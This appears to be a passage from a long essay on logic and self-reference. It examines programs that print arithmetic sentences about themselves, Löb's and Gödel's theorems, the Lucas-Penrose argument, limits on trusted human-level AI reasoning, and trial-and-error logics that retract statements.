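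Christiano replied that we should hold A fixed, for example as an emulation of the commenter's own brain, and ask what A should print. A cannot print "A does not print this sentence", even though some other program could, because the sentence would then be false. But A can do better than a single formal system by printing the system's theorems and then adding as many consistency statements as it can think of. According to Christiano, it can do better still by printing Con(A), which he defined as "For no statement S does A output both S and not S." A could not then print all the consequences of Con(A), so its output would not be closed.

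He concluded that a program that plays the game well does not end up with a closed set of sentences. This surprised him, and he guessed that most mathematicians would expect a good player to print everything its statements imply.

### Why study the game?

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, asked why A should print Con(A) as an isolated statement. The agent could add a consistency statement to its axioms and use the stronger theory, which would give it the consequences too. Even an infinite sequence of consistency statements fits into one theory. (Turing had studied sequences of this kind in his doctoral thesis, the subject of *What Alan T. did for his PhD* (2011).)

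After Christiano explained his definition, Nesov took him to be claiming that a good agent probably doesn't just list the theorems of a formal system. On this reading, the reasons were that many strategies produce output that is not closed, and that there is no clear sense in which being a formal system is optimal. Nesov accepted this, but he doubted that it was natural or useful to interpret an agent's output as logical statements at all, and he asked why the setting was worth considering.

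Christiano answered that he tends to think about agents in terms of their "beliefs", and to apply intuitions about his own beliefs to problems in decision theory. He designed the game to inform those intuitions, some of which conflict with the incompleteness results. This is a good reason for someone who already thinks of beliefs as sentences, but it doesn't give someone who infers beliefs from choices, as Savage did, a reason to start. A document published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a more practical reason. An easy way to describe a system that is uncertain about what various programs do is to write claims about the programs in a formal language and design a method of assigning them probabilities.

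According to a further comment on the rules of the game, if an agent prints a sentence, that sentence probably follows from some formal system, so printing everything else that follows from that system seems harmless.

The programs in the rest of this discussion are added illustrations, since the participants did not work through any particular program. All of these programs rely on PA, which we can assume to be sound.

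### A program that prints its own consistency

Let A be a program that prints all the theorems of PA and one further sentence, c, which is "A never prints both a sentence and its negation". A can contain a description of its own code, so c is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. It also looks true, because PA's theorems don't contradict one another and c seems to mean only that the same holds for everything A prints.

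In fact c is false.

1. Suppose that PA proves ¬c.
2. Then A prints ¬c, because it prints every theorem of PA. It also prints c.
3. So A prints both a sentence and its negation, which means that ¬c is true.
4. PA can follow lines 1 to 3 from A's code, so PA proves □¬c → ¬c.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬c.
6. A therefore prints both c and ¬c.

Since ¬c is true, the error is in c, which A added, and not in PA. Everything A prints would be true if it left out c.

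A also loses the game without being closed. Every sentence follows from c and ¬c together, but A never prints "0=1", because PA does not prove it. So to print Con(A) safely, an agent has to hold back the right sentences, not just some of its consequences.

A small change of wording makes the extra sentence true. Let A′ be a program that prints the theorems of PA and the sentence "A′ never prints 0=1". The extra sentence is not "0=1", so A′ prints "0=1" only if PA proves it. PA can prove this from the program's code, so it also proves that the extra sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Every sentence A′ prints is true, including the extra one, which PA does not prove.

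The two wordings are equivalent for a closed set of sentences, because "0=1" follows from any contradiction. They can differ when the set is not closed, as with A, which contradicts itself but never prints "0=1".

The output of A′ is not closed, because A′ does not print, for example, the conjunction of its extra sentence and "1=1". Suppose we redesigned the program to print every consequence of what it prints, and updated the extra sentence to describe the new program. The output would then be a theory that includes a statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so the new program would print "0=1". This is the kind of case Christiano had in mind, where a program can truthfully print something about itself only if it doesn't print all the consequences.

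### A program that checks its earlier output

Another way to repair A is to make it check each sentence before printing it. The repaired version, B, first prints the sentence "B never prints both a sentence and its negation". It then goes through the theorems of PA in order, skipping any theorem that is the negation of a sentence it has already printed, or whose negation it has already printed.

B's first sentence is true because of how B works, whatever PA proves. When applied to B, the argument against A fails at line 2, because B would skip the negation of its first sentence even if PA proved it. PA can also prove B's first sentence, by proving that no step of the program adds a contradiction to the list.

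The first sentence is therefore a theorem of PA. Since PA is consistent, B never skips anything, and it prints exactly the theorems of PA. Its output is closed and includes a true statement of its own consistency. So Christiano's remark that A cannot print all the consequences of Con(A) does not hold for every program, because it depends on how the program works.

B doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem. PA proves that B never contradicts itself, but it does not prove that B prints every theorem of PA. If PA proved both, it would prove its own consistency. We know that B prints every theorem of PA only because we have assumed that PA is consistent.

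This is also why B's first sentence should not reassure anyone who doubts PA. Even if PA were inconsistent, B would never print both a sentence and its negation, because it would print whichever came up first and skip the other. This resembles Rosser's definition of provability, under which a proof counts only if no proof of the negation comes earlier. Some philosophers have hoped to use such definitions to rescue Hilbert's programme. In *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) discusses Sergei Artemov's argument that the standard formula for the consistency of PA is stronger than the claim it should express, so Gödel's second theorem does not defeat Hilbert's programme. Chow recalls that Michael Detlefsen had argued for the same conclusion long before, relying heavily on Rosser's definition, but that he himself was not convinced.

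In the printing game, the check doesn't add to the sentences B prints, because B's statement about itself was already a theorem of PA. B therefore prints the same sentences as a program that lists PA's theorems without checking anything.

### A program that endorses each of its sentences

The third program goes further than consistency. P prints all the theorems of PA and also, for every sentence x,

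if P prints x, then x.

P cannot print "everything P prints is true" as a single sentence, because arithmetic has no formula for "true". It can only print a separate conditional for each sentence, including false sentences. For 0=1, it prints "if P prints 0=1, then 0=1".

All the conditionals "if P prints x, then x" are true, which we can show by induction on the length of x. Suppose the conditional is true for every sentence shorter than x, and suppose that P prints x. If x is a theorem of PA, it is true because PA is sound. Otherwise x is one of the added conditionals, "if P prints y, then y", for some sentence y. Since x contains y, y is shorter than x, so the conditional for y, which is x itself, is true by our supposition. In both cases x is true, so the conditional for x is true.

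P therefore prints only true sentences. It also accepts, for every sentence, that if it prints the sentence, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory containing PA can prove the corresponding claim about its own proofs.

P avoids the paradox because its output is not closed under deduction, meaning that P does not print every sentence that follows from those it prints. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "P does not print D", much like the commenter's sentence about A. P prints this equivalence, which is a theorem of PA, and the added conditional "if P prints D, then D". Together they imply D, by the same steps as in the Knower paradox, with "prints" in place of "knows". But P never prints D, because D would then be false, and P prints only truths. The paradox reaches a contradiction only through the proof rule, which P does not follow.

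The argument doesn't depend on the rest of P's design. If any program prints only truths, including the corresponding two sentences about itself, its output is not closed. Christiano was right in this respect, because a truthful agent can print certain true sentences about itself only if its output is not closed.

Another objection in the exchange came from a commenter who doubted that people can be confident that whatever they are confident about is true. This claim refers to itself, and the commenter thought that Löb's theorem could turn this into a contradiction. The corresponding claims for P lead to no contradiction, because Löb's theorem needs closure as well as self-trust, and P lacks closure. Two years later, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano and his collaborators instead kept the usual laws of probability and gave up exact self-knowledge.

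### What happens if we close P's output?

The commenter who saw no harm in printing all the consequences has a good reply. Let Q be a program that prints everything that follows from P's output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, so Q, like P, prints only truths. Q prints everything that P prints and more, including D, which is true because P does not print it.

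Both programs print infinitely many sentences, so we can't tell which plays better by counting truths. But if a program does better whenever it prints all of another program's truths and some others, Q beats P. By the same standard, if a truthful program's output is not closed, a program that prints the closure of that output beats it, since the closure is also true and contains more sentences.

However, the sentences that Q gains, "if P prints x, then x", are about P's output, not Q's. To have self-trust, Q would need to print "if Q prints x, then x" for every x. If we added those sentences and closed the set again, we would get a new program, and the sentences would still be about Q. If we also updated them to describe the new program, it would print every sentence, including "0=1".

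Q prints exactly the theorems of T₁, the theory that the reservoir's controller used so that it could approve a successor using PA. T₁ is PA plus "if PA proves x, then x" for every sentence x. If x is not one of P's added conditionals, then P prints x if and only if PA proves x, and PA can verify this from P's code. So "if P prints x, then x" is provably equivalent to "if PA proves x, then x". If x is one of the added conditionals, then P certainly prints x, so "if P prints x, then x" is equivalent to x itself, which is a conditional about a shorter sentence. Repeating this step eventually leads to a sentence that is not an added conditional. So every conditional that P adds is equivalent to "if PA proves y, then y" for some sentence y.

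This makes P's self-trust less impressive than it looked. P can endorse each of its own sentences because it draws so few conclusions from them. Adopting P's design would not let the controller hand the reservoir over to a machine like itself. The controller needs to combine a statement such as "if my successor proves that opening gate 3 is safe, then it is safe" with other premises and act on the conclusion, but P prints each premise and may never print the conclusion.

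A new program, P₂, beats Q. It prints all the theorems of T₁ and, for every x, "if P₂ prints x, then x". The same induction shows that P₂ prints only truths, since T₁ is sound. It prints everything that Q prints and also, for example, "if P₂ prints 0=1, then 0=1", which is equivalent to the consistency of T₁. The closure of P₂'s output, the theory T₂, then beats P₂. We can continue like this forever, alternating between programs with unclosed and closed outputs, each of which beats the one before.

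Christiano could object that this compares different programs, when he asked us to hold one fixed. P cannot improve its play by becoming Q, just as A cannot print "A does not print this sentence". If P added D to its output, D would be false. When an agent makes statements about "what I print", closing its output changes what those statements are about.

On this reading, an agent with P's design can print "if I print x, then x" for every x, and an agent with Q's design can't. But Q can truthfully print "whenever I print x and 'if x then y', I also print y", which P can't, because it is false of P. The rules of the game don't specify which statement is worth more. So the game supports Nesov's cautious version of the claim, that there is no clear sense in which being a formal system is optimal, but it doesn't show that every good player avoids closure.

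### Generating a theory without being one

Any program that prints sentences generates a theory, even if the program draws no inferences itself. The axioms are the sentences it prints, and the theory consists of everything that follows from them. This is a formal theory because it is closed under deduction and a program can list its axioms.

| Program | What it prints besides theorems of PA | Theory that its sentences generate | Does it print the whole theory? |
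|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | "A never prints both a sentence and its negation" | The inconsistent theory, which contains every sentence | No |
| **A′** | "A′ never prints 0=1" | PA plus "PA is consistent" | No |
| **B** | Nothing | PA | Yes |
| **P** | "If P prints x, then x", for every x | T₁ | No |

Gödel's theorems apply to each theory in the third column and so limit what the program can truthfully print. One commenter pointed out that an agent cannot avoid these limits by choosing what to withhold. If an agent prints only truths, the theory its sentences generate is sound, so it does not prove some truths of arithmetic. The agent doesn't print those truths either, because everything it prints belongs to the theory.

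The second theorem also rules out a stronger version of Con(A). Suppose a program prints the theorems of PA and the sentence "no contradiction follows from what this program prints". The theory it generates proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the sentence is false. This holds however few consequences the program prints, because the sentence is about everything that follows from its output. An agent can therefore truthfully print that it never contradicts itself, as B does, but it can't truthfully print that its statements are consistent with one another.

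But some facts about the generated theory are not facts about the program. If we modelled A as the theory it generates, we would wrongly predict that it will print "0=1". If we modelled P as T₁, we would predict that it prints D, and conclude from Löb's theorem that it cannot endorse all of its own sentences. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Löb's theorem depends on three conditions and "P prints" violates P2, the one that requires modus ponens. For example, P prints "if P prints 0=1, then 0=1", and it prints the theorem that if this conditional is true, P does not print "0=1". But it does not print "P does not print 0=1", because PA would have to prove its own consistency first.

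If an agent's sentences generate a theory, we can use Gödel's theorems to find truths the agent will never state. To apply Löb's theorem to what the agent says about its own statements, we also need to know that it states everything that follows from them, and that its theory can prove that it does.

Nesov gave another reason to distinguish an agent from the theory its statements generate. He thought an agent might acquire its axioms gradually, through its decisions and observations. For example, the agent discussed earlier may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and immediately performs any action it proves it will not perform. If its search for proofs is unlimited, it cannot prove in advance from a consistent theory which note it will take. Once it has taken the $10 note, it can observe this, add "I took the $10 note" to its axioms, and use that axiom to plan its next decision.

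Someone who watched the agent for its whole life could collect all these axioms into a single, stronger theory that correctly describes each of the agent's choices. But the agent could not have used that theory to make those choices. If it had started with an axiom implying that it would not take the 5, its rule would have made it take the 5, and the axiom would have been false.

A commenter asked why anyone should bother with this, since it does not lead to stronger theories than existing ones. Nesov agreed that it doesn't, but he was interested in how decisions affect the theories an agent uses to make them. He regarded all talk of an agent's formal systems as a way of understanding the agent, which is just a program.

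## Do the statements of people who change their minds form a theory?

The philosopher John Lucas made the best-known attempt to apply Gödel's theorem to people. In 1961 he argued that the human mind is not a machine, because for every machine there is a truth that a person can recognise and the machine cannot produce. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if he was right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of humans, even in principle.

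### Lucas's argument

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), states the argument in terms of the sentences that a person accepts. Applied to Lucas, it runs:

1. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that Lucas accepts. S includes the axioms of PA.
2. Let S⁺ be the closure of S, which contains everything that follows from what he accepts.
3. Suppose his mind is equivalent to a program. Then a program can print S, so S⁺ is a formal theory.
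4. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true sentence G that S⁺ does not contain.
5. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. He therefore accepts G, so G is in S and in S⁺. This contradicts line 4, so his mind is not equivalent to a program.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, starts instead from the machine, which he takes to be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", with its built-in assumptions as the axioms and its operations as the rules of inference. He describes the dispute as a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and Lucas names a truth it can't produce. The opponent may then build a machine that produces this truth, and Lucas names another truth that the new machine can't produce. If the new machine adds Gödel sentences to its axioms automatically, a finite rule still generates them all, so they belong to a single theory with its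 own Gödel sentence.

Treating Lucas as a theory matters most at line 5. G is true only if S⁺ is consistent, so he has to judge that no contradiction follows from what he accepts, even by inferences he has never made. It isn't enough that he has never asserted both a sentence and its negation. In the printing game, a program that prints PA's theorems could truthfully print that it never contradicts itself, but not that no contradiction follows from what it prints.

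### Are people consistent?

Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, so Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert any statement.

This reply assumes that the machine's statements are closed under deduction, since only then would a contradiction put every other sentence among them. The people in Parikh's example hold inconsistent beliefs about equality but still deny that pigs fly. So the fact that people won't assert just anything doesn't show that their beliefs are consistent. Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. The logician Martin Davis pointed out that Frege, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent.

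Lucas also considered a machine that hides its contradictions. Whenever it proves both p and not-p, it rejects the one with the longer proof. He thought this could not be a model of a mind, because the machine would apply modus ponens or not depending on the conclusion. We would call a person who did this irrational, but people may reason irrationally, and Lucas's argument was supposed to be about what people are, not how they should reason.

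Lucas must also know that he is consistent. If S⁺ is a consistent theory, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas answered that this rules out only a formal proof within the system, and that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. But a machine can also assert its own consistency, and if it includes this assertion among its axioms, it becomes inconsistent. Lucas's confidence in his consistency therefore doesn't show whether he is a mind or a machine.

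*The Unprovability of Consistency* adds that, besides believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent", Lucas would have to know that his beliefs are exactly the sentences in S, since G is about that particular set. One could resist the argument by holding that nobody is fully aware of their own mathematical beliefs.

### Gödel's more careful conclusion

Gödel made a weaker claim in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or no human proof could settle certain problems about polynomial equations.

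To see why, let H be the set of arithmetical sentences that people could prove with unlimited time, and suppose that all of them are true. H is closed, because anyone who could prove A and "if A then B" could prove B. If no program prints H, the first alternative holds. If a program does print H, the arithmetical sentence that expresses H's consistency is true but not in H, by the second theorem. Its negation is false, so that isn't in H either. No human proof could then settle the question. (Gödel could express such questions as problems about polynomials.)

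This argument doesn't require anyone to recognise that H is consistent or to know which program prints it, so it avoids the objections to line 5. If people are machines, they may be unable to tell which machine they are. Gödel said that nobody can consistently claim to see that a given system of axioms and rules is correct and also believe that it contains all of mathematics.

The argument requires H to contain no errors, so it is about an idealised mind that never has to retract anything. Koellner makes this idealisation explicit by taking "the mind can be mechanized" to mean that an idealised human mind and an idealised finite machine would produce the same mathematics.

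### Can someone believe that her beliefs are consistent?

Schwarz thinks Lucas's argument makes a more basic mistake in assuming that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes. In the Knower paradox, someone can prove a sentence from premises she seems to know, although the same premises imply that she doesn't know it. Line 5 relies on the assumption that following a proof is enough to know its conclusion, which fails in the paradox.

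He then gives an argument about beliefs, which can be false. Let B\* be the set of sentences that follow in PA from a person's beliefs. Suppose a program can print her beliefs, and they are consistent with PA. Then B\* is a consistent formal theory. The formula "x follows in PA from what I believe" meets Löb's three conditions, so by Löb's theorem B\* does not contain "no contradiction follows from what I believe". Everything she believes is in B\*, so she doesn't believe this sentence either.

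According to a version of this result in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, if someone believes that "1+1=3" does not follow from her mathematical beliefs, then it does follow from them.

Schwarz argues that a mind that is not a machine may be no better off. Two of Löb's conditions hold whatever the person believes. The third requires that if A follows from her beliefs, then "A follows from what I believe" follows from them too. A program that prints her beliefs would guarantee this, but Schwarz thinks introspection is enough: whenever she believes a sentence, she believes that she believes it. Suppose she believes A₁ and A₂, and A follows from them. By introspection, she believes "I believe A₁" and "I believe A₂". PA can prove that A follows from A₁ and A₂. Combined with those two beliefs, this implies "A follows from what I believe".

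Schwarz's sketch treats introspection as an axiom, so the person must accept the general principle as well as satisfy it. Accepting it makes a difference. Suppose that "I believe" is a new symbol in Eve's language, not an arithmetical description of a program. Eve believes the axioms of PA and the sentence "no contradiction follows in PA from what I believe". She also believes "I believe A" for every A that she believes, but has no general beliefs about introspection.

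Eve's beliefs are consistent. We can build them up in stages, starting with PA's axioms and the sentence about contradictions. These are all true if we interpret "what I believe" as the empty set. At each later stage, we add "I believe A" for every A already included, and all the sentences are true if "what I believe" refers to the set from the stage before. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of her beliefs, so they would all be included by some stage. But the sentences at each stage can all be true together, so no contradiction follows from them.

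Eve therefore believes, correctly, that no contradiction follows from her beliefs. If she also came to believe, correctly, that a particular program prints exactly what she believes, her beliefs would form a theory that is generated by a program and implies its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that theory would be inconsistent, so Eve can consistently believe that her beliefs are consistent only if she doesn't know which program prints them.

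Schwarz concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, like our concept of truth. We can use them safely in most contexts, but he thinks no serious philosophical argument should rest on them.

In April 2026, a commenter whom Schwarz addresses as Alexander objected to drawing conclusions about the person from B\*. Suppose her only mathematical belief is "0=0", and she also believes that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. The second belief is about herself, so it is not the arithmetical sentence that B\* omits.

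Alexander added that people have only finitely many arithmetical beliefs. The obvious way to describe them in arithmetic is to list their code numbers. But a sentence that contains a large number usually has a code larger than that number. The sentence "no contradiction follows from what I believe" would contain the whole list, so its own code would be larger than any on the list. The person wouldn't believe this sentence, for a reason that has nothing to do with Löb's theorem. Alexander acknowledged that a more efficient coding scheme might avoid this.

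Two days later, Schwarz conceded that his argument about belief had a gap. He still suspected a real paradox and found it odd that even B\* can't contain the sentence. Alexander agreed that the result about B\* is surprising. So here too, the finite set of sentences a person believes needs to be treated separately from the theory those sentences generate.

### Trusting someone else

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use similar mathematics to compare people with artificial intelligence systems. Their definitions are strict:

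- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that an accurate system that people trust cannot reason at human level. One of the problems is to decide whether a program halts on every input. For any system, they construct a program that takes as its input another program P and a record T of the system's work. It proceeds as follows:

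1. It checks whether T is a possible record of the system examining P and concluding that P always halts. If not, it stops.
2. Otherwise it runs P on the input (P, T) and gives a different output from P's.

If the system is accurate, the second step runs only programs that always halt, so the constructed program always halts. But the system can never output that verdict. If it did, we could give the constructed program its own code and the record of the verdict as input. The program would then run itself on that same input, and its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

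Anyone who trusts the system can give this short proof that the program always halts. But the proof relies on the premise that the system is accurate, which the person may only have assumed. She is like a controller that uses the theory T₁ and relies on a successor that uses the weaker theory T₀. We could revise the system to solve this problem, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the revised system would be unable to solve some other problem.

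The theorem doesn't show that people have an ability that machines lack. If Lucas is equivalent to an accurate program, a colleague who trusts that program can solve a problem that Lucas can't. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas, they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from every possible system.

They prove a related result for systems that state probabilities. Suppose a system always finishes, and any probability it gives that a program halts is within 0.25 of the true probability. Then some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system gives no probability for it. Logical inductors avoid this limit because their prices can be badly wrong on any single day.

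### Procedures that change their minds

Real mathematicians withdraw some of the sentences they accept. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that sometimes adds an unproved sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to its axioms and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas replied that if definite rules govern these changes, Gödel's method still applies. He added in a footnote that the method works as long as the additional sentences are computably enumerable.

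But the sentences that such a machine keeps forever need not be computably enumerable. A program could print every sentence the machine accepts, but the list would include sentences it later drops. When a sentence is accepted, there may be no way to tell whether the machine will keep it.

In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's* (1961, published in a journal in 1965), Putnam asked what a program can decide if it may change its yes-or-no answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be correct, but nothing has to indicate that it is the last.

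For example, a program can answer "no" when asked whether another program halts, then change its answer to "yes" if the other program halts. Its final answer is always correct, although Turing proved that no program can decide every such question without revising an answer. Putnam compares this to induction in science. Someone who always bets on the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but she never knows whether she has made the last one.

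He also proved that if the number of changes has a fixed limit, such as five for every question, these procedures decide exactly the sets that we can build from computably enumerable sets using "and", "or" and "not". They can decide more sets if there is no fixed limit.

### A complete theory by trial and error

A program that can retract its statements can settle every question of arithmetic consistently. The program that Mercier and colleagues used to assign probabilities does this by accepting each sentence on a list until it finds that the sentence contradicts PA combined with the earlier choices. It then accepts the negation instead and reconsiders every later sentence.

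The program changes its choice for the first sentence on the list at most once. Its choices for the first two sentences can change at most three times, because there are only four combinations and the program never goes back to one it has rejected. In general, its choices for the first n sentences change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. If PA is consistent, the program therefore settles on either A or ¬A for every sentence A, and the set of sentences it keeps is consistent with PA. This set is also closed under deduction, because keeping the negation of a consequence would make it inconsistent.

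Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can print this set without retracting anything. The sentences kept forever are closed under logical deduction, but they are not a formal theory, because no program can list axioms for them.

The sentences the program keeps for ever are not all true either. If "PA proves 0=1" is first on the list and PA is consistent, the program keeps this false sentence for ever, because PA cannot refute it. Lucas had noticed this danger, and he thought a machine that could make such a mistake was no model of the human mind. Reordering the list can avoid this mistake, but no order avoids every mistake, because Putnam's procedures can decide only sets that some formula of arithmetic defines, and Tarski proved that no such formula defines the set of arithmetical truths.

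### Jeroslow's experimental logics

Robert Jeroslow's *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975) introduced a general model of reasoning with retraction. Hájek's *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) uses a simplified version, in which an experimental logic is a program that determines which sentences a reasoner accepts at each moment. A sentence is recurring if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many moments, and stable if she accepts it at every moment from some point on. If she forever accepts the axiom of choice on weekdays and doubts it at weekends, the axiom is recurring but not stable.

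A logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable, so that the reasoner eventually makes up her mind about each sentence. According to Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, convergent logics produce exactly the sets that Putnam's procedures can decide. (The model is an idealisation, since every person accepts sentences at only finitely many moments.)

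Other logicians have tried to model more closely how mathematicians revise their axioms. Amidei, Pianigiani and colleagues describe one such system in *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) and show that Putnam's procedures can also decide every set it produces. A later paper, *Trial and error mathematics*, compares three kinds of system and finds a complete extension of PA that only one of the three can produce.

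Jeroslow proved that a form of Gödel's first theorem still holds for convergent logics. A sentence is universal if it states that every number passes some finite check, as "no number codes a proof of 0=1" does. Let K be the set of sentences that a convergent logic keeps for ever. If K is consistent, contains PA and is closed under deduction, then it lacks some true universal sentence. To see why, suppose K contained them all.

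1. If the reasoner stops accepting a sentence D for good, there is a last moment at which she accepts it, or she never does. "D is not accepted after that moment" is universal and true, so K contains it. K therefore also contains "D is eventually never accepted".
2. If she eventually always accepts D, K contains "D is eventually always accepted", for the same reason.
3. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose D so that it is equivalent to "D is eventually never accepted".
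4. If K does not contain D, then by line 1 it contains "D is eventually never accepted", and so it contains D after all.
5. If K contains D, then by line 2 it contains "D is eventually always accepted", which contradicts D. So K is inconsistent.

Both cases are impossible, so K lacks a true universal sentence. But the proof doesn't identify the sentence, and this matters for Lucas's game. Gödel's method is mechanical, and it finds a missing truth for any consistent theory. No mechanical method can do this for every program that retracts. If there were one, a program could apply it to its own code and put the resulting sentence at the top of its list. If that sentence is true, it is consistent with PA, so the program keeps it forever, and the method has failed to find a missing truth. Lucas might have some other way to find one, but he would have to show that he does.

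### What a reasoner gains by giving up closure

A reasoner can permanently keep every true universal sentence if the set of sentences she keeps need not be closed under deduction. She accepts each universal sentence until she finds a counterexample, and any other sentence only once she finds a proof in PA. If PA is sound, every sentence she keeps permanently is true. These sentences include the consistency of PA, and Goldbach's conjecture if it has no counterexample.

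Jeroslow's theorem implies that the statements she keeps are not closed under deduction, and that no convergent logic can keep all of them and be both consistent and closed. If programs can't retract statements, one that prints the closure of a truthful program's output does at least as well in the printing game as the truthful program. Once retraction is allowed, there may be no program that can produce the closure, so a good player can have a reason not to produce a theory.

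Godziszewski draws too strong a conclusion from a related theorem. He shows that if we add to PA all the universal sentences undecidable in PA, trial and error cannot decide the closure of the result. He concludes that undecidable sentences cannot be learned this way. But the reasoner just described eventually reaches the right answer about every universal sentence, including those undecidable in PA, even though trial and error cannot decide the closed theory that the true ones generate.

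Gödel's second theorem does not hold in its usual form for agents that change their minds. Suppose a program R goes through the axioms of PA in order and accepts what it can prove from them. If it finds a contradiction, it permanently drops the last axiom involved and every axiom after it. PA proves that no contradiction follows from the sentences R keeps permanently, because R would eventually drop an axiom used to derive one. If PA is consistent, R never drops an axiom, so it keeps exactly the theorems of PA, including this statement about itself. Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that PA can prove its own consistency when we describe its axioms in a similar way.

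The statement is stronger than "R never contradicts itself", since it covers everything that follows from what R keeps. It is compatible with Gödel's theorem because "R keeps x for ever" does not satisfy Löb's third condition. It would not reassure anyone who doubts PA, because PA does not prove that R keeps all of PA's axioms.

Lucas thought that a mind can assert its own consistency, partly because people can decide to be consistent by resolving to withdraw part of any contradiction they discover. R is a machine that follows the same policy.
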